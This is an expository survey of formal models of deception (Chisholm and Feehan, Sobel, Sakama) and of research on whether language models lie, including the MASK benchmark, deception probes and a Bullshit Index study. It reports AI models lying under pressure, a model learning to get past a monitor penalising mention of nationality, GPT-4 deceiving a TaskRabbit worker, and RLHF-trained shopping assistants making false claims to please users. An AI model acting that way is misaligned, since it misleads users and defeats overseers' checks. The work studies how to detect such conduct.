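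A program can also do more than accept or reject a transaction. Blackwell (2009), in *A reasoning agent for credit card fraud using the event calculus*, designed an agent to advise online merchants who can't be sure who is paying. It recommends actions that reduce the merchant's risk and can negotiate to complete sales that the merchant would otherwise refuse. It might suggest delivering only to the cardholder's registered address, which is a small inconvenience to an honest customer but makes a stolen card much less useful.

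Ana is a swindler selling her own car. If she copies the wording and price of a normal gearbox overhaul, her false entry will look like thousands of real ones, and an anomaly detector will probably pass it. Someone who thought about her goals might notice that she had skipped every oil change for three years and then apparently paid for a major overhaul a month before selling the car. An honest owner might do that too if the gearbox had broken down, so Ben should call the garage before he accuses her.

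## How many kinds of deception do the models distinguish?

Fraud is deception that also breaks a rule. Other kinds depend on what the deceiver says, if anything, and what happens to the victim's beliefs. In *The Intent to Deceive* (1977), the philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan set aside what is said and distinguished eight kinds of deception by their effect on the victim and by whether the deceiver causes that effect or allows it.

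### Eight ways to mislead Ben

Chisholm and Feehan's scheme makes three two-way distinctions. Ana either does something to Ben's beliefs (*commission*) or lets something happen to them (*omission*). Ben either ends up with a false belief (*positive* deception) or merely lacks a true one (*negative* deception). Either way, Ben may have newly entered that state or already been in it.

The gearbox is faulty in all eight of these examples.

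| Effect on Ben | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| He acquires a false belief | Ana tells him the gearbox is sound | Her brother tells him so, and she lets it pass |
| He keeps a false belief | He assumes it is sound, and she talks him out of an inspection | He says how glad he is that it works, and she doesn't correct him |
| He loses a true belief | He heard it grind, and she chatters until he forgets | His phone rings and he forgets the grinding, and she doesn't remind him |
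| He goes without a true belief | She hides the estimate for the repair | He has never thought about gearboxes, and she leaves it that way |

In the second row, Ana's act counts if Ben would otherwise have given up his false belief. Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that it may be enough if her act made him less likely to give it up.

Mahon compares the case in the third row to the film *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, in which a company erases its clients' memories of former lovers. The clients become ignorant of their past, but Mahon doesn't think the company has deceived them.

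The eight kinds can overlap. Suppose Ben has heard the gearbox grind, and Ana persuades him that the noise came from the exhaust and that the gearbox is fine. He loses a true belief and gains a false one. A person with consistent beliefs can't believe both a falsehood and the truth it contradicts, so positive deception always leaves such a victim without a true belief as well.

### Putting the scheme into logic

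Sakama and Caminada formalised this classification in *The Many Faces of Deception*, using a logic of action and belief developed by the philosopher Ingmar Pörn and others. They defined deception by commission and by omission, and studied how intended deception relates to lying.

The action operator E ("brings it about that") from the formulas for fraud can illustrate roughly how such definitions work. Let p be the false claim that the gearbox is sound.

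| Kind | Formula |
|---|---|
| Positive, by commission | ¬p ∧ E_a B_b p |
| Negative, by commission | ¬p ∧ E_a ¬B_b ¬p |
| Positive, by omission | ¬p ∧ B_b p ∧ ¬E_a B_b p ∧ ¬E_a ¬B_b p |
| Negative, by omission | ¬p ∧ ¬B_b ¬p ∧ ¬E_a ¬B_b ¬p ∧ ¬E_a B_b ¬p |

The third formula means that Ben wrongly believes the gearbox is sound, and that Ana neither gave him this belief nor took it away. The last means that he doesn't know about the fault, and that she neither kept him ignorant nor told him.

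There are only four formulas because none of them refers to time. A logic can distinguish a new false belief from an old one only if it also represents what Ben believed beforehand, as Sakama's later causal logic does.

The formulas for omission are also far too broad. A stranger who has never heard of Ana's car satisfies them, having neither caused Ben's belief nor ended it. A usable definition has to add that the person knew about the mistake and could have corrected it, or had a duty to.

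In Sakama and Caminada's account, deception is a form of reasoning about causes and is inherently nonmonotonic. Suppose we know that Ana told Ben the gearbox was sound and that he believed it afterwards. We would normally conclude that she caused his belief. If we then learn that he wasn't listening, and that his uncle had told him the same thing that morning, we withdraw the conclusion.

Caminada's earlier weather forecast example was nonmonotonic because the *victim* might withdraw a conclusion, whereas here the person judging whether Ana deceived Ben might withdraw one.

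It can also be hard to say what caused a belief when there are several causes. Suppose Ana and her cousin separately tell Ben that the gearbox is sound, and either statement alone would have convinced him. If causing a belief means that the victim wouldn't otherwise have held it, then neither of them deceived him, because the other's statement would have convinced him anyway.

### Misleading with true words

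Chisholm and Feehan's eight kinds of deception don't separate lying from paltering. Ana could tell Ben that the gearbox is sound, or praise the wheels so that he infers it is. Both are the same kind of deception, because in each case he acquires a false belief through her commission.

People can also mislead with true words without paltering. In one of Mahon's examples, a thief who is asked whether he stole some money answers in an ironic tone, "Yeah, right, of course I did." He did steal it, but his tone makes the listener believe he didn't. BIC's half-truth doesn't cover this case because it requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the literal meaning of the words.

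Chisholm and Feehan discuss a childless beggar who says, "All my children need medical attention." If he thinks the sentence is neither true nor false, since there are no children for it to be about, he isn't lying under the traditional definition. In standard logic the sentence is even true, because any claim about all members of an empty group counts as true. The beggar deceives the passer-by through the implied claim "I have children", which he never states.

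Jocelyne Vincent and the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi wrote about deceiving people with true statements in *On the Art of Deception: How to Lie While Saying the Truth* (1981). Swati Gupta, Kayo Sakamoto and the psychologist Andrew Ortony later attempted a comprehensive analysis of verbal deception in *Telling It Like It Isn't* (2012).

### Exaggeration

Alan Wagner claims, in the title of a paper from AAAI's 2015 symposium on deceptive machines, that the most intelligent robots are those that exaggerate. Exaggeration is hard to represent in the logics because it depends on how far a statement is from what the speaker believes. If Ana believes her car has done 60,000 miles, telling Ben 55,000 and telling him 5,000 both count as lies in BIC, with no difference between them. Sakama and colleagues' maxim that agents should lie no more than they need to makes sense only if some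 lies are larger than others, but the formula for a lie has no measure of size.

Whether an exaggeration misleads also depends on what listeners expect. Suppose sellers in a town usually rate their cars two points too high out of ten, and Ben has learned to subtract two. If a seller whose car deserves a six says "eight", Ben correctly concludes that it is a six. But if an honest seller with the same car says "six", Ben wrongly concludes that it is a four.

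In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) describes a model he developed with Navin Kartik in which all the senders overstate their position and nobody is fooled. Sellers' inflated claims and letters of recommendation can work this way, and Sobel calls such claims lies without calling them deceptive.

### Lying, deception and damage in games

Sobel, an economist, can separate the two because he defines them in different terms. In his model, a sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who then chooses what to do.

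Sobel defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state. The definition requires a shared language, but it doesn't depend on the sender's intention or the message's effect on the receiver. Under this definition, irony is usually a lie. A true message need not be the *whole truth*, which Sobel defines as a message that identifies the actual state exactly.

Deception depends on the receiver's beliefs instead. A message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message, n, that would have left the receiver closer to the truth:

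μ(· | m) = k μ(· | n) + (1 − k) ρ

Here μ(· | m) is the set of probabilities the receiver assigns to the possible states after hearing m, k is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a set of probabilities that gives the true state zero probability. The beliefs that m produces are therefore a mixture of those n would have produced and beliefs that rule out the true state. The message n must also leave the true state with a nonzero probability. If there are only two states, the receiver gives the true state a lower probability after hearing m than they would have after hearing n.

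In the earlier example, Ben thinks there is a 20 percent chance of a fault and is certain that Ana is unhelpful. Her praise for the wheels raises his estimate to 33 percent. She has moved him towards the truth, but she has deceived him in Sobel's sense, because he would have been almost certain of the fault if she had admitted it.

If we instead compared Ben's beliefs with those he had before she spoke, she wouldn't have deceived him. Sobel rejects this alternative because it could count a message as deceptive even if the receiver ignores it, and because in some situations it would leave the sender no way to avoid deceiving. His definition avoids the first problem, and also avoids the second when the set of messages is finite. But it is so demanding that a householder who stays silent deceives a burglar who would have believed the truth about where the valuables are.

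A message is *damaging* if another message would have led the receiver to a better decision. Suppose Ben buys a car only if he thinks the chance of a fault is below 25 percent. If he trusts Ana completely, her praise lowers his estimate to 5 percent and he buys the faulty car, so the message is damaging. If he distrusts her, his estimate is 33 percent and he doesn't buy. He would have made the same decision if she had admitted the fault, so she has deceived him without damaging him. Deception can also help the receiver, for example by keeping them from a self-destructive choice.

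Sobel's distinction matters to regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission counts a practice as deceptive only if it has a material effect on a consumer, so its rule corresponds to his definition of damage.

Sobel treats all errors alike by default, so exaggeration is no easier to measure than in BIC. When the states have an order, as mileages do, he suggests counting a belief that is off by one as closer to the truth than a belief that is off by two.

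### The kinds compared

This table lists the main kinds of deception from all the models. Where definitions conflict, it uses the one that gives the kind its name.

| Kind | Speaker's belief about the statement | Literally true? | Intention | Must it succeed? | Norm broken | Models that can express it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | False | Either | Hearer believes it (disputed) | No | Be truthful | BIC, announcement logic, FIDE |
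| Bullshit | None | Either | None required | No | Have evidence | BIC, announcement logic, FIDE |
| Paltering | True | Yes | Hearer draws a false conclusion | Disputed | Be informative | BIC; Bayesian models; FIDE in part |
| Double bluff | True | Usually | Hearer believes the opposite | No | None of Grice's | BIC's operators |
| Exaggeration | False by some distance | No | Hearer overestimates | No | Be truthful | Game theory, if states have an order |
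| Withholding | No statement | – | Hearer doesn't learn the fact | No | Be informative, or a duty to disclose | BIC, Sakama's causal logic |
| Pandering | Any | Either | Please the hearer | No | Be truthful | FIDE |
| Sobel's bluff | Speaker knows the facts | Needs no literal meaning | Speaker gains | In the speaker's own estimate | None, in poker | Game theory |
| Fraud | False | Usually not | Usually gain | Yes | A law or duty | Logics with obligation |

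The last column contains mostly logics because they define kinds of deception, while the other traditions mainly take their definitions from elsewhere. Forbus's analogy programs could match cases of any kind in the table if someone described the beliefs and intentions in each case. The text classifiers and the ACT-R model of lie detection have only two outputs, honest or deceptive, so they can't distinguish kinds of deception.

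### What changes the count?

Researchers count differently mainly because they disagree about what deception is. In Chisholm and Feehan's scheme, there is one kind if deception means intentionally giving someone a new false belief. Including false beliefs that the deceiver helps to maintain makes two, including true beliefs that the victim loses or is kept from gaining makes four, and including omissions makes all eight. If unintended deception also counts, each of the eight has an intended and an unintended version.

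**Success.** Most philosophers count an act as deception only if it succeeds. Schauer and Zeckhauser require success for paltering too, but Mahon objects that a misleading true remark is still a palter if the listener sees through it. In Sobel's model, deception depends on how the sender expects the receiver to interpret her message. If Ana has misjudged Ben, she may therefore deceive him in Sobel's sense while he remains perfectly well informed. In equilibrium her expectations are correct, so this mismatch does not arise.

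**Intention.** Mahon gives the example of Steffi, who tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Chisholm and Feehan's broadest definition counts this as deception, while many other philosophers would say only that she misled him. Some take a position in between, that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead others, whether or not anyone intends it. This definition would suit programs, which may have functions even if they have no intentions.

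**Silence.** The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) counts both hiding information and presenting false information as deception, and observes that people are more likely to condemn deception by commission than by omission. Chisholm and Feehan also count hiding, but admit that Augustine and Aquinas didn't call it deception. Silence can even be a lie if everyone has agreed what it means. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror named Eric Meza neither spoke nor raised his hand when questioned. The court took this as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

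Van Ditmarsch's "bluffing" means the same as "bullshit" in BIC, but Sobel uses "bluff" differently. He defines a *charade* as behaviour the sender would not choose if the receiver knew everything the sender knows, and a bluff as a charade that also deceives.

Suppose Ana pays £80 to advertise her car in a magazine for owners of well-kept cars, and this convinces Ben that the car is sound. The advertisement is a bluff, because she wouldn't have paid for it if Ben already knew about the faulty gearbox. A poker player who bets heavily on a poor hand is also bluffing, but she isn't bullshitting, because she knows what she holds. A student who takes a course that teaches nothing, only to show employers how able she is, engages in a charade but doesn't deceive them.

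Ana's remark about the brakes, which she has never checked, is bullshit but not a bluff in Sobel's sense. If Ben already knew about the brakes, it would make no difference to her what she said. Sobel proves that charades, and therefore bluffs, can't occur in equilibrium under this condition. His basic model also can't represent her ignorance, because the sender always knows the state of the world.

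**Trust.** Chisholm and Feehan consider lying a breach of faith, so a speaker lies only if he thinks the hearer is justified in expecting honesty. In an example from Kant, a robber seizes a man by the throat and asks where his money is, and the man says he has none. Chisholm and Feehan say he isn't lying. The legal philosopher Charles Fried agrees that lying breaks trust but thinks the man does lie, because anyone who asserts something implicitly promises that it is true. Under BIC, the man also lies, since its formula refers only to the statement, the man's belief and his intention.

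### A list or a set of features?

Chisholm and Feehan's eight kinds are all the combinations of three features. Mechner (2010), in *Anatomy of Deception*, sorts deception by different features. The effect on the victim can be direct or indirect, intentional or unintentional, and gradual or sudden. It can result from the victim misperceiving something, failing to perceive it or predicting wrongly. If these features combine freely, there are 24 kinds. Forbus's laptop thief, who replaces the computer with something of the same weight, relies on the owner failing to perceive the theft.

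People's judgements seem to depend on features too, at least for lies. Sobel describes a study by the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who wrote eight stories, one for every combination of three conditions: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Each condition affected whether people called the statement a lie. The speaker's belief mattered most, and the four stories most often called lies were those in which the speaker believed the statement was false. With only one story for each combination, some of the differences could come from the stories themselves. Still, each missing condition made a story somewhat less of a lie in people's judgement, which one would not expect if they were applying a fixed definition.

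*In the Mind's Eye* argues that the types of deception have at best what Wittgenstein called a family resemblance, meaning that they are alike without all sharing any one trait. This is to be expected if each type is a combination of features. A lie and a palter share an intention, and a palter and a guilty silence both leave out something relevant, but a failed lie and a successful silence have very little in common.

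The features aren't fully independent, however. Silence has no literal truth value, and nobody with consistent beliefs can believe a statement both true and false, so any complete table would have some empty cells. Some features also have more than two possible values, since exaggeration comes in degrees and every new disclosure law creates another way to commit fraud.

The number of kinds is unlimited because speakers and listeners can have beliefs about each other's beliefs. In the joke about the two travellers, Pavel uses a double bluff when he truthfully says "Pinsk" so that Trofim will think he is going to Minsk. Mahon also describes a *triple bluff*, in which the speaker says something false to a listener who expects a double bluff. If Pavel were really going to Minsk, he could say "Pinsk", expecting Trofim to take this for a double bluff and conclude that he is going to Pinsk.

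In the triple bluff, as in an ordinary lie, Pavel is going to Minsk but says "Pinsk", knowing that this is false and wanting Trofim to believe it. BIC therefore classifies both acts as lies, while Chisholm and Feehan's definition excludes the triple bluff because Pavel never asks Trofim to trust him. The two acts differ only in what Pavel expects Trofim to think about Pavel's intentions, and a sufficiently suspicious Trofim could always make Pavel add another layer of bluff.

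## Can a large language model lie in the sense these models define?

The 2015 symposium on deceptive machines closed with a debate over whether a machine can deceive anyone. The US Department of Defense had recently issued a new manual on the law of war. As Ahmed and colleagues describe it, the manual treats autonomous systems as mere weapons, which can't have obligations. The panel discussed a further argument that if deceiving someone always means breaking a norm, and machines have no obligations, then only people can deceive.

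Most lawyers and policy-makers apparently share the manual's view that these systems are tools. On this view, a system is no more responsible for deception than the pen Ana uses to forge an entry in the service book. But AI researchers are trying to build agents whose intelligence and autonomy approach those of people. If they succeed, it is hard to see why such agents could never have duties, perhaps including a duty not to deceive and, in war or espionage, a duty to deceive.

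The argument also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the future of AI. Most definitions of deception, including D1 and D2, don't mention a norm, and neither does BIC's formula for a lie. Isaac and Bridewell's framework, FIDE, includes a norm of truthfulness, but only as a goal that a liar ranks below some other goal, and a program can rank goals without having legal obligations. So if machines have no duties, they can't commit fraud, or lie in Chisholm and Feehan's sense of breaking faith, but they might still deceive in most of the other senses.

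### Do people say that a robot lies?

In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) asked 333 people in the United States about a hotel receptionist called Ken. A guest wants to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want visitors, so he says that she isn't in the hotel. Half the participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and half that he was an advanced robot. In some versions of the story the manager was in her office, and in others she had just left the hotel without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true.

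When the statement was false, 92 percent said that Ken lied, whether he was a person or a robot. When it happened to be true, 75 percent said that the person lied and 64 percent said that the robot did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In every group, about three-quarters or more thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest, although when the statement was true, participants were significantly more likely to say this of the person than of the robot. They blamed the robot as much as the person.

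Kneer concludes that the ordinary concept of lying applies to robots just as it does to people. But the story in the experiment states what Ken *thinks* and describes the robot as able to make its own decisions. The experiment therefore shows that people will call a robot a liar once they accept that it has the relevant belief. It does not test whether any real machine has such a belief.

Kneer also worries that someone who runs a smear campaign with a chatbot might escape some of the blame, because in earlier experiments, people who blamed a robot judged the humans who used it less harshly. This is a practical reason to keep the legal question of responsibility separate from the question of whether a machine can lie.

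### Beliefs that nobody wrote down

A modeler using BIC writes down what Ana believes, and anyone can look up the beliefs that Clark's Lying Machine stores. A large language model has no such list. It is a network of billions of numbers adjusted in training to produce suitable text, and researchers have to infer its beliefs and intentions, if it has any, from its behavior or from activity inside the network.

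Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain why this question is hard to answer. They focus on *strategic deception*, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and contrast it with simpler kinds found in animals. A stick insect misleads predators merely by its shape. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet and then play in the garden. Perhaps it wants its owner to form a false belief, or perhaps it has only learned that whining opens doors. One test is whether the dog gives up when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it carries on regardless, it is probably following a habit.

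Language models raise the same question. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide its reasons, or training might have given it a habit of describing some nationalities more harshly.

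If we know two of the things a person or animal believes, wants and does, we can usually work out the third. If Ana tells Ben that the gearbox is sound but has booked a repair for Monday, the booking shows that she doesn't believe this, because we know roughly what she wants. Nobody knows what a language model wants, or whether it wants anything. If it only converses and gives two contradictory answers, there is also no further action to show which one it believes.

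### Defining belief and intention by choices

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define an agent's beliefs and intentions by what it would do in other circumstances, without looking inside it. They use *structural causal games*, diagrams that show which facts and decisions affect which others and what each player gains. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definitions and applies them to a small war game.

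In the game, a defender is strong with a probability of 90 percent and otherwise weak, and only the defender knows which. The defender either holds its ground or retreats. An attacker sees the move and decides whether to attack, and scores a point for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone. The defender gets 2 points if it isn't attacked. It also gets a point for holding its ground if it is strong, or for retreating if it is weak.

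Suppose the attacker attacks only defenders who retreat. A weak defender then has these options:

| What the weak defender does | What the attacker does | Defender's points |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its ground | Leaves it alone | 2 |
| Retreats | Attacks | 1 |
| Retreats, if the attacker were certain not to attack | Leaves it alone | 3 |

So weak defenders hold their ground, as strong ones do. The attacker can't do better either, because nine out of ten defenders who hold their ground are strong.

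- **Belief.** An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. The attacker leaves the weak defender alone, as it would a defender it had seen to be strong, and it would attack if it saw the weakness. It therefore falsely believes that the defender is strong.
- **Intention.** An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to act differently were that outcome guaranteed. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the weak defender would retreat and collect 3 points. It therefore holds its ground in order to prevent an attack.
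- **Deception.** One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver does not believe it.

The weak defender meets all three conditions for deception, but only because the last one says "does not believe" rather than "believes the opposite". It would hold its ground whether it was weak or strong, so by this definition of belief it has no belief about its own strength. It would therefore count as a deceiver under D2 but not under D1, and in BIC's terms it would be bullshitting. This result is odd, because the player can see its own strength. It comes from defining belief by behaviour in a single game, where a good bluffer's behaviour does not reveal its strength.

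The definition is also broad. Suppose Ana doesn't mention the gearbox but cuts the price so that Ben will buy. He wouldn't buy if he knew about the fault, so he falsely believes that the gearbox is sound. Ana doesn't believe this, and she intentionally caused his decision. By this definition she has deceived him, even though she conveyed nothing false by cutting the price.

Because the definitions refer only to behaviour, a program can check whether a strategy meets them. Sahbane and colleagues trained agents while a program tested each new strategy in every possible situation and rejected any that was deceptive. In the war game, the defender learned to retreat when it was weak. Removing the defender's influence on the attacker during training worked equally well. But in another game, where an agent could gain only by influencing its partner, removing that influence left it with nothing to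 learn. Testing every situation is feasible for games this small, but not for open conversation.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention in the same style, and the definition is intended to cover language models that act as agents. Under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision can affect that outcome and the outcome affects its *utility*, the score it is trying to raise. The rules of the war game specify every player's utility, but for a language model, researchers would first have to find out what it is trying to achieve, information that Smith and colleagues say is missing.

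### Asking twice

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) infers a model's belief from the answer it gives when it has no reason to lie. Its definition of lying, taken from Mahon, requires that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement.

The benchmark, a standard set of tests, contains about 1,500 examples. Each concerns a checkable claim, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

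1. The model receives a *pressure prompt* that gives it a reason to state a falsehood. It might, for example, have to write a press release for someone who would benefit from a different figure.
2. The model receives a neutral question about the same claim, three times. For yes-or-no claims, it also gets two indirect questions. If the answers agree, they count as its belief.
3. Another language model works out which version of the claim each answer supports, and a program compares them.

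The benchmark counts a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief. It doesn't count evasive answers or cases in which the model has no consistent belief. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure, which include pressure to invent statistics, to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and to double down on a falsehood from earlier in the conversation.

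Ten leading models released by early 2025 lied in between 27 percent (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63 percent (Grok 2) of cases, and none was plainly honest in more than 46 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). This supports Ren and colleagues' main argument that tests of factual accuracy don't measure honesty.

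MASK's procedure measures less than its definition of lying requires. Ren and colleagues check whether the model asserts something while believing the opposite, which is van Ditmarsch's precondition for a lying announcement. They don't check separately for the intention to mislead, which they write is built into the examples. They also exclude omissions, so a sales assistant that praised the wheels and kept quiet about the gearbox would pass as honest.

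### Liars and actors

Actors on stage also meet van Ditmarsch's precondition, and Smith and colleagues think many of the lies in MASK may be acting too. In one example, according to the model's instructions, it is a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House, and only it knows that there has been an incident. When the president asked whether the documents were secure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as one would in a story. MASK would count this as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini "believed" it was talking to the president.

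Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would be likely to encounter instructions like MASK's in real use. Three of the four rated most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than instructions from real applications. When asked who had probably written the prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often answered that it was an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that asking about plausibility may itself lead a model to detect that a scenario is artificial. They also point out that MASK's designers wanted to measure a general tendency, not to label single conversations.

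Ren and colleagues tried to avoid obvious fiction, and some evidence supports them. After GPT-4o answered, they removed the pressure, for example by taking the model out of its role, and asked whether the answer had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 84 percent of cases, which confirms that the model could identify which of its statements were false. This doesn't distinguish lying from acting, because an actor would also say after the performance that a line was false.

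An instruction to deceive creates a similar problem. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses the Liars' Bench collection, and counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got something wrong that it otherwise gets right. The person who wrote the instruction intended to deceive, but the model may only have been obeying.

Smith and colleagues give an example from an early version of the same collection. The user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Gemma 3, another Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. The wrong letter is a lie under the collection's rule, but a speaker who admits the falsehood in the next sentence can hardly be trying to make anyone believe it.

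### Looking for lies inside the network

If we can't tell what a model believes from its words, we may be able to tell from its network. As a language model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. A *probe* is a classifier that takes these numbers as input. It works much like the classifiers for hotel reviews, but its features come from inside the language model. Researchers train it on activations from honest and deceptive answers and hope it will recognise new lies.

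To test a probe, researchers need answers they know to be lies. Suppose they train a model to claim that the sky is green. The model lies only if it still believes that the sky is blue. But it may now believe the claim, or may have learned to produce the words without any belief about them. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

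The three researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore trained 13 models of their own. One kind believes that the user is female and denies knowing it. It uses the feminine form *allée* when translating "I went to the bakery" into French, but when the user asks whether it knows their gender, it answers that it has no information. Its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering, states both the belief and the decision to deny it. On new tasks where the belief was useful but the model wasn't asked about it, such as translations, the better version acted on the belief 78 percent of the time.

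The translation resembles Ana's booking for a gearbox repair, because it is an action that contradicts what the model says. Cooney and colleagues then compared how well several detectors caught these trained lies with how well they caught lies that a model had been prompted to tell. Their measure, balanced accuracy, averages the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

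| Detector | Lies on instruction | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on its reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using its replies to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Two of the three detectors performed at or barely above chance on lies that models had been trained to tell. The probe on "did you lie?" kept some of its accuracy. It had worked well when a prompt told a model to keep the same secret about gender, so its drop in accuracy probably comes from the training rather than the kind of lie. The other two detectors did badly even when the model was only prompted to keep the secret.

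A language model that read the chain of thought was much better at detecting trained lies, scoring 0.82. But Cooney and colleagues had kept only the conversations in which the chain of thought revealed the belief, which gave this detector an advantage. Such a detector would miss a lie if the model did not write down its reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this method is circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already detects its lie, so researchers can test detectors only on lies they can identify some other way. These may not include the lies that matter most for safety.

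Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a probe that caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while raising false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues also found a discrepancy in the code that set the alarm threshold, and after they corrected it, the probe caught 73 percent. If one answer in a hundred were deceptive, fewer than half of the corrected probe's alarms would be true.

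Cooney and colleagues found that, across 31 models of very different sizes, detectors identified lies told on instruction more reliably in more capable models. Nobody knows whether the same holds for lies that models were trained to tell. The researchers conclude that detectors may help as one tool among several, but can't yet support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Training a salesman

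BIC classifies each remark separately as bullshit or not. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, measure indifference to the truth over many statements instead of one. For each statement, they estimate the model's belief p, the probability it gives to the statement in a multiple-choice question, and record its claim y, which is 1 if it calls the statement true and 0 if false. Their Bullshit Index is

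BI = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between p and y. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 0.99 and the index is close to 0. If it claims exactly the opposite each time, r is −0.99 and the index is again close to 0, because a consistent liar's claims depend on its beliefs as much as an honest speaker's do. If it claims that the first and last are true and the middle two false, r is 0 and the index is 1.

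A salesman who says yes to everything cares less about the truth than most people do, but the index can't measure this. His claims never vary, so there is no correlation to calculate.

Liang and colleagues used the index to study reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. They tested small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. Each model played a shopping assistant, and a customer asked for a product with a certain feature. The researchers controlled what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. This table shows how often one model, Llama-3-8b, claimed that this product had the feature.

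| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285, but the model's estimated beliefs didn't become correspondingly less accurate. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model could still tell what was true but had become less committed to reporting it.

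They call all of this bullshit, but the logicians would separate bullshit from lying. If the assistant claims a feature it has no information about, that is bullshit in BIC. It lies if it knows the feature is missing and intends the customer to believe the claim.

Liang and colleagues also had a language model look for four forms of misleading talk: paltering, unverified claims, vague "weasel words" and empty rhetoric. In the shopping scenarios, paltering increased the most after RLHF, by 57.8%. It also became the most harmful form. With the other forms held constant, the estimated loss to customers from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89 on the researchers' scale, while the loss from unverified claims hardly changed. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, paltering rose by only about 7.9%.

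These figures are less reliable than the ones in the table. When people judged the same texts, they barely agreed on which contained bullshit, with scores between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic judge matched the majority of people 70 to 90 percent of the time, but a majority is weak evidence when people disagree this much. Paltering also requires an intention to mislead, which the judge could only estimate from the text. Still, the collections of human lies have no label for paltering, and here the researchers at least knew what information the speaker had.

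Asking models to reason before answering increased paltering and empty rhetoric, with GPT-4o-mini's paltering rising by 11.5%. Telling an assistant to serve the interests of both the customer and a company increased all four forms, as one would expect from FIDE.

### What developers have measured

Companies that build language models have used "honesty" to mean different things. Ren and colleagues quote a 2023 document in which Anthropic described its honesty tests as checking whether its Claude models provide accurate and factual information. The result of such a test does not depend on the model's beliefs or intentions, so a model that sincerely repeated a common mistake would fail.

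OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes how the model pretended to be visually impaired to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The incident closely fits Fowler and colleagues' plan for a guard robot. It includes a goal, a false belief that would serve the goal (presumably that the worker is helping a person), and a supporting falsehood to make that belief plausible. But one incident can't show how often a model behaves this way.

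According to Smith and colleagues, xAI, the developer of Grok, had adopted MASK in its risk management framework by 2025. This brings a developer's measure much closer to the philosophers' definition, because MASK compares statements with beliefs rather than facts. Like most of the other tests, it still assumes intention without testing for it.

| Test | What stands in for belief | What stands in for intention |
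|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tests | Nothing | Nothing |
| Causal games | How the agent would act if it observed the opposite | Whether it would act differently if the outcome were guaranteed |
| MASK | Consistent answers to neutral questions | The design of the scenario |
| Liars' Bench | A correct answer in other circumstances | An instruction to deceive |
| Models trained to keep a secret | The chain of thought, and behaviour on other tasks | Nothing |
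| Bullshit Index | Probabilities in a multiple-choice question | Nothing |

### Is "belief" the wrong word?

Liang and colleagues cite Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, who hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and define a language model's bullshit by its designers' intentions. On this view, a chatbot can no more lie to Ben than a brochure can, so researchers should ask what its designers were trying to do instead of searching for the model's beliefs.

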